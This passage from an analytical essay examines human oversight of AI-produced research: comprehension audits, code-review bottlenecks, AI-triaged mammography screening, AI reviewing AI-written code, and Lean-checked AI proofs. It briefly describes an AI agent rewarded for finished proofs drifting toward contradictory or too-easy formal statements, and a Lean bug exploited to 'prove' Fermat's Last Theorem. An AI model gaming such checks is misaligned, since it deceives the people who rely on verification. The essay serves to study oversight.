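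Being able to check a machine's work is different from avoiding automation bias. Someone who accepts a machine's answer too quickly may still be able to work out later what went wrong, while someone who distrusts the machine may no longer know how to check it.

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. They reason that AI makes up for gaps in people's knowledge until something unusual happens and people have to manage without it. That explains why an organisation might *discover* the loss suddenly, but the loss itself could still be gradual. They report no experiment of their own and give no way to calculate the threshold.

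Bodkin and colleagues turn the general idea into an examination with a pass mark and a penalty. They examine the team as a whole, while Lin and colleagues mostly want the person who signs off to understand the work. A team could pass a comprehension audit, then, even if the person who approves the work understands very little of it. If people fall short, Lin and colleagues would allow an organisation to retrain them, redesign their job or give the responsibility to someone else.

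### Objections to the audits

Perhaps the most serious objection is that a team can understand its work and still be wrong. In the second fictional example from Bodkin and colleagues, an engineer gets an odd test result, runs the test again, gets a normal result and reports only that one. She cannot justify leaving out the first run, but she passes the audit because she knows what she did and can discuss it. The auditors only recommend more rigour. Bodkin and colleagues reasonably want to keep the audit focused on understanding, but a company would need some other check to catch her mistake.

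Another objection is that AI might review AI-written work better than people do, just as programmers rely on compilers without reading their output. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown AI review to be adequate for safety, so people should keep understanding the work until somebody makes a strong case that they can stop. They are right to require that evidence, but human review should have to be shown adequate too. Planting errors in the work and counting how many each kind of review catches would compare the two directly.

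The auditors may also have a reason to be lenient if the company pays them or controls their access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits by outsiders whom the company does not choose. They admit that few people have the necessary expertise, and that companies in a race might weaken the audits. To avoid creating a new moral crumple zone, they make the team responsible as a group and forbid retaliation. But if a failed audit delays a major release, everyone in the company will probably know who could not answer the question.

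No AI company has tried comprehension audits. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise covers testing what the staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits. It would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the auditors' introduction to the company. Two auditors would grade each team independently, and the pilot would count as a success only if they agreed at least 90% of the time.

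The pilot could show that the audits are practical and that auditors grade consistently, but not that the audits work. If every team passed, the teams might understand their research well or the questions might be too easy. One way to tell would be to give a few people who never worked on a project a day with its files, present them to the auditors as team members, and see whether the auditors noticed.

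## When checking takes longer than producing

A comprehension audit covers a small sample of a company's research, but ordinary review is supposed to cover all of it, and every item takes someone time to check. If machines produce work faster than people can check it, the field has a verification bottleneck, meaning that checking has replaced production as the limit on its speed.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

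Amdahl's law gives how much faster a whole process becomes when only part of it speeds up. It is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the work they can share.

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. The rest, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before.

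Suppose a team spends 100 hours on a batch of experiments, 75 producing the results and 25 checking them. AI agents then make production eight times faster, cutting it to 9.4 hours. The batch now takes 34.4 hours, which makes the team 2.9 times faster. Even if production took no time, the 25 hours of checking would keep the team from becoming more than four times faster.

Machine-made work may also take longer to check, because each batch contains more of it or nobody can explain it. If checking takes 50% longer, the batch needs 37.5 hours of checking and 46.9 hours in total, and the gain falls to 2.1. Checking then takes up four-fifths of the team's time, up from a quarter before automation.

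Even the 2.1 figure depends on the people who used to produce the results being able to help check them. If they can't, and the original checkers still have only 25 hours, the checkers will finish two-thirds of a batch in the time they used to finish a whole one. Unless someone skips checks, output then falls by a third, even though production is eight times faster.

### What happened in hundreds of firms

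The best evidence on the bottleneck comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). It uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software lets firms monitor their engineers' work. The records cover code, reviews, calendars, finished tasks and when each firm adopted AI coding tools.

The study uses a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that adopted a tool at different times. Suppose one firm adopts coding agents in March and a similar firm adopts them in September. If code output grows by 40% at the first firm over those six months and by 10% at the second, the estimated effect of the agents is about 30 points, because the first firm's output would probably have grown by 10% anyway.

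This works only if early and late adopters would have developed the same way without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that legal and security approval takes longer at some firms than at others for reasons that have little to do with growth. That is plausible, though a firm that hurries its approvals may also be pushing its engineers in other ways.

The estimated effects of coding agents are larger in the new version, released on 14 November 2026, than in the August version. Woodruff (2026) summarises the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

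| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Recorded work events | about 300 million | 445 million |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Changes submitted for review | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | no significant increase | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The August version had ruled out an increase of more than 12% in finished tasks, so the new estimate is just outside the old range. Agents may have improved and users may have become more practised during the extra months, but the set of firms also changed. In both versions, finished tasks increased much less than code did.

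Much of the difference seems to arise in review. In the November version, the time between submitting a change and getting it approved rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9%, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Reviewers left 38.6% more comments on each change and, in the August version, sent back a larger share for revision. Firms also shifted labour from coding to review, with time spent on coding falling by 22.7% and time spent on review rising by 43.4%.

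These figures are somewhat hard to reconcile if a longer review always means more reading, because with 35.7% more changes and 58.5% more time on each, firms would have needed more than twice as much review labour. Some of the extra time was probably spent waiting, for example for an author to answer a comment.

Still, the typical firm does not seem to have responded by approving everything. Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams approve everything, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff concludes that the bottleneck is a working safeguard, because reviewers are catching bad changes and sending them back. That is probably part of the explanation, but some of the extra code may have been unnecessary. Woodruff also notes that firms which pay to monitor their engineering may be more disciplined than most,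 and that the paper has no data on serious failures after release.

The result looks like the opposite of what Bodkin and colleagues found in public code, where comments per line fell by more than half. In Chen and Stratton's firms, changes became only about 6% longer, so comments per line must have risen by roughly 30%. Perhaps paid staff whose managers are watching review more carefully than people working on public projects. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found that reviews in 103 public repositories became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived, but the same happened in repositories without agents. Something other than the agents may therefore explain much of the decline in public code.

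Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found an even larger gap between code and finished products. AI tools raised coding activity by 180%, but the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. They attribute this to people still being needed at the later stages, though review is only one of these. They estimate that AI effort and human effort have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that if human effort becomes 10% more expensive relative to AI, producers shift the mix towards AI by only about 2.5%. In Amdahl's law the elasticity is in effect zero, since no amount of production can replace a missing check.

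### What reviewers notice

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft. Of those asked, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began to write code, and 22% said it had become easier. About a third said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half the time. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

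Part of the problem is that authors no longer always understand their own code. 49% of respondents said authors were unable to explain or justify a change more often than before, while 26% said this happened less often. Reviewers used to be less strict with colleagues who had a good record, but one interviewee now checks every change as if an intern had written it, because it is impossible to know how much of it the colleague has read.

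The LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers supports the same conclusion, though its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and has an interest in finding that review is a problem. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Although 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before accepting it, 58% said that they understood what the code was for without understanding every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

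### Slowing down, hiring and sampling

The simplest response to a growing queue is to produce less. At the company Newman and colleagues studied, 18% of respondents had used or seen a rule that blocked changes above a certain size. Such limits keep people involved and give them a fair chance of understanding what they approve, but the organisation gives up part of the speed it wanted. Chen and Stratton use simulations to estimate this loss. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off, whereas if review speeds up as much as coding has, output rises by 341.4%. These results depend heavily on the model, but Woodruff expects managers to read them as a reason to stop review from holding up output.

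A milder version requires authors to check their own work before anyone else sees it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 27% of respondents placed this among the two most helpful of 14 strategies, more than chose any other. It moves some of the checking to the people who are producing too much and gives them a reason to learn what their agents have written. It works less well if authors ask another agent to do the self-review.

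Hiring more reviewers preserves human oversight in principle, and chip companies did it for years as verification grew. But it is slow, because reviewers have to know the code. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Reviews used to help new reviewers gain that familiarity. Newman and colleagues found that 62% of respondents agreed that they now see their exchanges with authors less as a chance to mentor them, while 19% disagreed. An overloaded team may therefore be training fewer of the reviewers it will need later.

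An organisation can also check only a sample. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours for 100 changes. She can spend six minutes on each, or half an hour on each of 20 picked at random. If a six-minute review catches 20% of serious faults and a half-hour review catches 90%, checking every change catches 20% of all serious faults, and checking the sample catches about 18% (90% of the fifth that fall into it). The sample also gives her a good estimate of how many serious faults the other 80 changes contain. But those faults still get through, so she is now on the loop for most of the work. She can learn that the process is getting worse and stop it, but she can't stop individual faults in the changes she didn't review.

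### Sorting mammograms by risk

Reviewers who check a random sample waste time on items that are almost certainly fine. Their time would be better spent where a fault is most likely or would do the most damage, if they could identify those places in advance. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer attention.

Breast cancer screening is the best-tested case of sorting by risk. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether one reader would be enough for most women if AI chose which mammograms needed two.

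In the trial described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022, after their mammograms had been taken. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of all mammograms at each score. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system could also mark suspicious spots, but radiologists were instructed to look at the image first and turn the marks on at the end.

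If nine-tenths of the mammograms need one reading and a tenth need two, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The actual reduction was 44.2%.

Reading less is worthwhile only if screening does not miss more cancers as a result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), which has the latest results, therefore reports on interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last round, after screening failed to find them.

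| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The last row is the number of cancers of the first kind divided by the total of both kinds, for example 338 ÷ (338 + 82). In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so false alarms did not increase.

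The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than in the control group. The observed rate was 12% lower, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the new method narrowly passed. The difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The evidence that AI support increased the number of cancers found at screening is much stronger.

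The benefit of that increase is in some doubt. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 had not spread beyond the place where they began, and some of those might never have spread.

MASAI also changed two things at once. Radiologists read fewer mammograms, but they had the AI's scores and marks. The trial therefore supports replacing a second reader with this particular AI system, but provides little evidence about removing the second reader without adding AI.

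At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, but most women lost a second, independent opinion. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, concludes that the results "potentially justify" using AI to reduce the pressure on radiologists, a much more modest step than replacing them.

Another limit concerns the radiologists' skills. There were only 16, most with more than five years' screening experience, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. They therefore read without AI in about half their sessions, which is roughly the kind of practice Bainbridge recommended. Radiologists at a hospital that uses AI for every mammogram will not get this practice unless the hospital arranges it. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce the method, according to Lund University, and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026)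 reports on a three-year trial set to involve nearly 700,000 women.

### Why the reduction could be tested

MASAI could test the reduction because most cancers are eventually found. When radiologists called a woman back, a tissue sample showed whether she had cancer. When they did not, the researchers followed her for at least two years, during which a cancer that screening had missed would usually be diagnosed. The researchers needed the control group to judge whether 82 interval cancers was a good result, because it showed how many cancers the old method would have missed in the same period.

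A software company could copy much of this by sorting its changes by risk, randomly assigning the low-risk ones to human review or no review, and counting the serious faults found in each group over the next year. Suppose one low-risk change in 200 has a serious fault and review makes no difference. To rule out a 20% increase in faults, as MASAI did for interval cancers, the company would need about 230 faults in each group, or 92,000 changes in total. A very large company has that many, but its agents would probably have changed before the year ended, whereas MASAI used a single version of its AI system throughout.

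Sorting by risk is harder to test for research results, because a laboratory that runs a few hundred important experiments a year can't split them into groups of 46,000. A false conclusion may also go unnoticed, whereas a tumour or a crash usually becomes obvious. If a company adopts a worse training method because of a faulty scoring script, the next model may still be better than the last one for other reasons, and nobody will go back to look for the mistake. Sorting experiments by risk may still be sensible, but the laboratory would have to judge for itself which ones are safe to leave unchecked, with no equivalent of interval cancers to show when it was wrong.

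### When AI reviews AI-written work

Many organisations now let AI do part of the checking. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, reports that its Copilot tool has carried out more than 60 million reviews and that more than one in five reviews on the site involves an agent, according to figures cited in *Agentic Code Review*. In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote.

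In a survey of developers by Newman and colleagues, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet those who used AI were slightly more likely to report difficulty keeping up, probably because people with too many reviews turn to it. This suggests that AI review has not yet removed the bottleneck, though it does not show that AI review is useless. In addition, 54% of respondents said the AI's comments missed some important problems at least half the time.

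A reviewer that misses some faults can still be very useful if it misses different faults from the author. Suppose an agent makes a serious fault in 10 of every 1,000 changes, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of these faults. One change in every 1,000 then gets through with a serious fault. A second reviewer, equally good and independent of the first, would reduce that to one in 10,000.

Now suppose that half of the faults come from a misunderstanding which the author and the AI reviewers share, so that no AI reviewer ever catches them. If *c* is the share of such faults, *d* the share of the others that each reviewer catches, and *n* the number of reviewers, then:

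share of faults missed = c + (1 − c) × (1 − d)ⁿ

A single AI reviewer misses 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%, of faults, so 5.5 faulty changes in 1,000 get through instead of one. A second AI reviewer reduces that only to about 5.05, and adding more can never bring it below 5. A person who catches only 60% of faults, but is just as likely to catch the ones every AI reviewer misses, would reduce it from 5.5 to 2.2, which makes her a much better second reviewer than another AI.

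The share of common faults in this example is invented, and nobody seems to know the real one for code. But there are good reasons to expect it to be substantial. An author and a reviewer built on the same model have learned from the same data. Even different models may work from the same ambiguous request, or lack the same knowledge that the team never wrote down. Newman and colleagues found that a third of respondents ran into AI comments that lacked such knowledge at least half the time. Their respondents rated running several AI reviews on one change as very helpful, but some interviewees noticed that the additional reviews sometimes found the same problems. Repeating a review is a good way to catch problems that one review missed by chance, but it works much less well for problems the model does not understand.

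A company can make the reviewer less likely to share the author's errors by using a model from another developer, or by giving the reviewer the specification without the author's explanation, which might lead it to the same mistake. Tests help because they check a program's output without relying on the reviewer's judgment, although an agent that has misunderstood the task may write tests with the same misunderstanding. Proof checkers, which mathematicians use, go further by checking every step mechanically. Shared errors are more serious when the work under review is evidence that an AI system is safe.

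The effect on human oversight depends on who makes the final decision. If AI comments on a change and a person then reviews it properly, she still oversees the change and has more information, although she may be less careful if the AI found nothing. After relying on AI, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient. Newman and colleagues collected strategies for most problems with AI review, but found none for this one.

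If the AI's approval alone is enough, people are on the loop at best. They can still exercise oversight by testing the AI reviewer, for instance with planted faults, as Clinton's team does at Anthropic, and by taking back the decision when it misses too many. Some of the planted faults should come from misunderstanding the request, since an AI reviewer is most likely to share that kind of error with the author.

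### Dropping the check

Some companies have stopped asking people to review code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By contrast, guidelines from Debian, which maintains a widely used operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require a person to review every change.

Dropping the check can be reasonable if there is a clear specification and other good evidence that the work meets it, which is why programmers could stop reading machine code. It is also more honest than having people approve work without looking at it. But it removes the person who might have noticed that the specification itself was wrong, so humans can only notice the damage afterwards and repair it.

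CodeRabbit, the survey's sponsor, has tried to keep that ability. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that the company releases most of its low-risk changes without human review, but tracks the defects each engineer introduces. An engineer who releases risky changes without asking for a review has to submit everything to a human reviewer until their record improves. Few organisations could do the same now. Only 22% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organisation counted the defects that reached users, and 24% said theirs tracked no measure of code review.

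## Mathematics, where a machine can check the work

Two AI models can share a misunderstanding that neither will catch in the other's work. Mathematicians can avoid most of this problem by using a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from what came before and applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. A mathematician can therefore be sure of a theorem whose proof no person has read. Few other fields have a check as good, so if experts in any field can oversee machine research without reading all of it, mathematicians should be able to.

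Checking proofs by hand works, but slowly. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Several mathematicians checked it for two months before a question from one of them exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles another year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* also reports that a prize announced in 1908 attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. AI has brought that problem back on a larger scale, and Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports that journal editors now receive more AI proofs than they can vet.

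### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians' most popular proof checker is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving that computer code is correct. Its user, who may be a person or an AI agent, supplies a formal statement and a proof. For example, this is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (a b k m : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
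    a + b = 2 * (k + m) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines are the statement that if *a* is twice some whole number *k* and *b* is twice some whole number *m*, then *a* + *b* is twice *k* + *m*. The last line is the proof, in which `rw` means "rewrite".

1. Replace *a* with 2*k*, so that the claim becomes 2*k* + *b* = 2(*k* + *m*).
2. Replace *b* with 2*m*, which gives 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*).
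3. Multiply out the right-hand side, using a fact from Lean's library. Both sides are now 2*k* + 2*m*, so the proof is finished.

Lean expands these instructions into a complete record of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. If someone changed the claim to 2(*k* + *m* + 1), it would be false, and no attempted proof would pass the kernel's check.

The tools that search for a proof can be enormous and full of bugs, or can be an AI model that guesses. Their mistakes normally lead to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem, so people need to trust only the kernel that checks the proof. The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one its author had in mind.

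### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians began to argue about machine proofs in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match.

Appel and Haken supposed that some map needed five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed by hand that it had to contain at least one of about 1,500 arrangements of regions. A computer then took over a thousand hours to show that if the map contained any of these arrangements, a smaller map would also need five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

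Some mathematicians objected that nobody could check the computer's part. The part done by hand was little more reassuring, because readers kept finding small mistakes in its hundreds of pages of diagrams. Others accepted the result but disliked the proof, because checking 1,500 cases did not show why four colours were enough.

In the 1990s another team found a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, but it still relied on a computer. Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, later settled the question of correctness with a formal proof in a proof checker called Coq. *AI Mathematician* (He, 2026) dates this proof to 2005. It covered both the reasoning and the calculations, so a sceptic no longer had to trust a special-purpose program or hundreds of pages of diagrams, but it didn't explain why the theorem is true.

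### The Kepler conjecture

The second dispute shows more clearly how human checking can fail. In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that the densest way to pack equal balls is the pyramid that greengrocers use for oranges, which fills about 74% of space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 300 pages of text and extensive computer calculations.

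The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees to check the proof. After about four years, they reported that they were "99% certain" it was correct, but that they could not certify all of the calculations and had run out of energy. The journal published it anyway. The referees were willing experts with plenty of time and the power to reject it, but they still could not finish checking the proof.

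According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, Hales wanted to convince the world that the proof was right. He started a project to formalize it, which means rewriting it in a form that a computer can check. He and his collaborators finished in 2014, after more than a decade, using two proof checkers older than Lean. Formalization removed the last 1% of doubt, but almost no other theorem could justify that much effort.

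### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Formalizing mathematics became much cheaper in 2026. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant of £1 million to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. In August, dozens of Claude agents formalized it in eleven days, in about 13 million lines of Lean. At one line a second, a person would need almost two years of full-time work to read them.

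According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who directed the work, occasionally told the agents what to prioritize, such as a theorem he wanted "done soon". He was therefore on the loop, and his oversight depended very little on following the proof.

The agents failed in their first attempts because they lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. They succeeded with a platform that kept a shared map of which statements depended on which. Before an agent began to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false statements early. The agents had a correct proof of a major intermediate step before they had a clear description of it. One of them read back through the finished proof to work out which of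 two published arguments it followed.

Buzzard compiled the code himself, on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also checked for cheating. He had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, then inspected the hundred or so it found, which were harmless. He had been 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct, so he thought the result added nothing to mathematics. But it convinced him that researchers would soon be able to formalize new work as they went along.

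### Errors in the enormous theorem

The next large formalization did turn up errors. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group is built from "simple" groups, and the classification of finite simple groups lists them all. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long, and few people alive have mastered it.

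The company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days, with engineers and mathematicians directing dozens of agents. The result has 43.1 million lines. People seem to have done more here than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and describes a plan of the proof that the team gave the agents at the start.

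Most of the errors the work exposed were minor, such as misprints or missing assumptions. But Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) counts 34 places where the formal proof had to depart notably from the published one. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true, and Axiom proved it in a different way.

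Specialists had relied on that faulty argument for decades, and the machine was better than they were at checking such details. But they were right about the classification itself, which suggests that experts can judge well whether a big result is true even when they miss errors in its details.

### Proofs that people have not yet understood

Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification, some results that AI proved in 2026 had no human proof to follow. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard certain calculations are.

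It compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables follow the same pattern, and without the minus signs, the permanent is much slower to compute by any known method. For a table of 30 rows and 30 columns, the determinant takes roughly 30³, or 27,000, operations, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2³⁰, or a billion.

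VP ≠ VNP says that no clever method based on addition and multiplication can bring the permanent down to a fixed power of *n*, the number of rows. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must be at least

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

for some positive constant *c*. The exponent on the right keeps growing as *n* grows, so the total eventually overtakes n², n¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both proofs come with Lean versions.

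A proof can be formalised in Lean well before anyone understands it. In October OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers at once. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards that proof for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) as saying the paper was so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". At that point, people had understood hardly any of the proofs.

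Mathematicians can check some AI results without a proof checker. The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps that use polynomials to send each point in space to another point. According to the conjecture, if a certain determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, polynomials can also reverse the map. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. A person can work out the determinant and then find two points that the map sends to the same place, so nothing can reverse it. An ordinary mathematician therefore has full oversight of the result, even without knowing how the model found it.

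### What people still have to check

For a long proof, people have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives an example of a short Lean statement that looks just like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake is harmless because nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the theorem about even numbers also assumed, by accident, that *a* = 2*k* + 1. No number can be both 2*k* and 2*k* + 1, so the assumptions contradict each other and the kernel would accept a proof of any conclusion, including *a* + *b* = 7. An AI agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to drift towards statements like this.

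The amount that a person has to read depends on the definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof.

| Result | Lines of Lean | What a person must read to check the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to a question of Grothendieck's about symmetry | 1,076 | A short statement that uses only standard definitions |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | One line, which matches the version in Lean's standard library |
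| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | About 5,600 lines of definitions |

Buzzard checked the first of these in under five minutes, as he recounts in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. But in November he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the classification. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof does guard against some errors, because if the definition of one group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list and nobody could prove that the list was complete. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove, so that error could still go unnoticed.

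A reader also has to check that the formal statement is the paper's main result. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the main theorem. In one case it covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always stated the main theorem, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

Lean itself can have bugs. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes one in which two ways of running the same code gave different answers. The company used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The bug was outside the kernel, and the proof relied on an extra assumption that Lean lists on request. But the kernel has had a bug too, so careful users also run an independently written checker, as Anthropic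 did.

These checks need experts, and there are few of them. Lean's standard library, Mathlib, is trustworthy because people review what goes into it. It had about 3,000 proposed additions waiting in September, and it does not accept reviews by AI. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage. So mathematics has a verification bottleneck too, but a much smaller one than it would have if people had to read the proofs.

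### What mathematicians want from a proof

A mathematician who understands a theorem but not its proof is in a similar position to a programmer who never reads machine code. But mathematicians often value a proof for its own sake, and few programmers have ever valued machine code that way.

William Thurston, a leading geometer of the twentieth century, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' real product is human understanding. He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand it, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was true. Early in his career, he proved theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, so quickly that others left the field. He thought they left because he had published results without passing on the way of thinking behind them, not because the subject was exhausted.

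AI companies could now have the same effect on many fields at once. Tao argues in *Math 2.0* (2026) that solving problems was always a proxy for more valuable goals. It was a good proxy while proofs were scarce, because somebody who solved a hard problem usually understood something new. Now that proofs are abundant, he thinks blindly pursuing them does harm. Calegari is more optimistic in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (2026). He complains that OpenAI's papers are "atrociously written" and that some are wrong, but he thinks that even solving every problem in a large research programme would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry.

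Many mathematicians expect their role to move towards choosing questions and explaining answers. Aaronson, introducing Braverman's *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), calls the choice of which mathematics is interesting a "final stronghold" for people. People may keep that choice, because better theorem-proving cannot refute someone's view of what is worth knowing. But mathematicians who say this have an obvious stake in it, and the choice would mean little if they no longer understood the options.

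*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that universities hire and train people on the basis of talks, discussion and oral examination, and rely less on published papers. This is close to a comprehension audit for mathematicians, but current incentives work against it. According to Computational Complexity, researchers have begun to use Lean to timestamp their claim to a theorem before they write it up in a way that others can follow.

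### What empirical research lacks

Tao points to two properties that make mathematics unusual. Mathematicians may disagree about which theorems are interesting, but they broadly agree on what a correct proof is. A proof also needs no experiment or outside data, so the file contains everything a checker needs. Two other properties matter for oversight. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so people can control a huge piece of work by reading a small part of it. The author's motives also hardly matter, because an honest mistake and a deliberate trick both have to get past the same kernel.

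Some AI research is close enough to mathematics to share these advantages. A team could prove that a program meets its specification, as the developers of the CompCert compiler did. But most of the important claims are about how a model behaves, and researchers have to test those by experiment, which a proof checker cannot do.

The researcher whose scoring script discarded long answers could have asked for a formal proof that the script correctly divides the number of false answers by the number of answers scored. The proof would have succeeded, because the division was correct and the mistake was in which answers the script counted. She could have required the script to score every answer, but only if she had thought of that problem in advance. Even then, she could not have proved mathematically that her 1,000 questions resembled the ones users ask. Some parts of alignment research don't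 even have an agreed way to tell whether an answer is right.

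## How much of AI research people still do and understand

Proof checkers can't verify most experiments, so AI companies still need people who understand the research well enough to notice when a result is wrong. During 2026 the leading companies published figures on how much of this research their own models do, partly because of the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. None claims to have reached this point. The figures are fairly good evidence of how much work people have handed over, but much weaker evidence of how well people still understand it.

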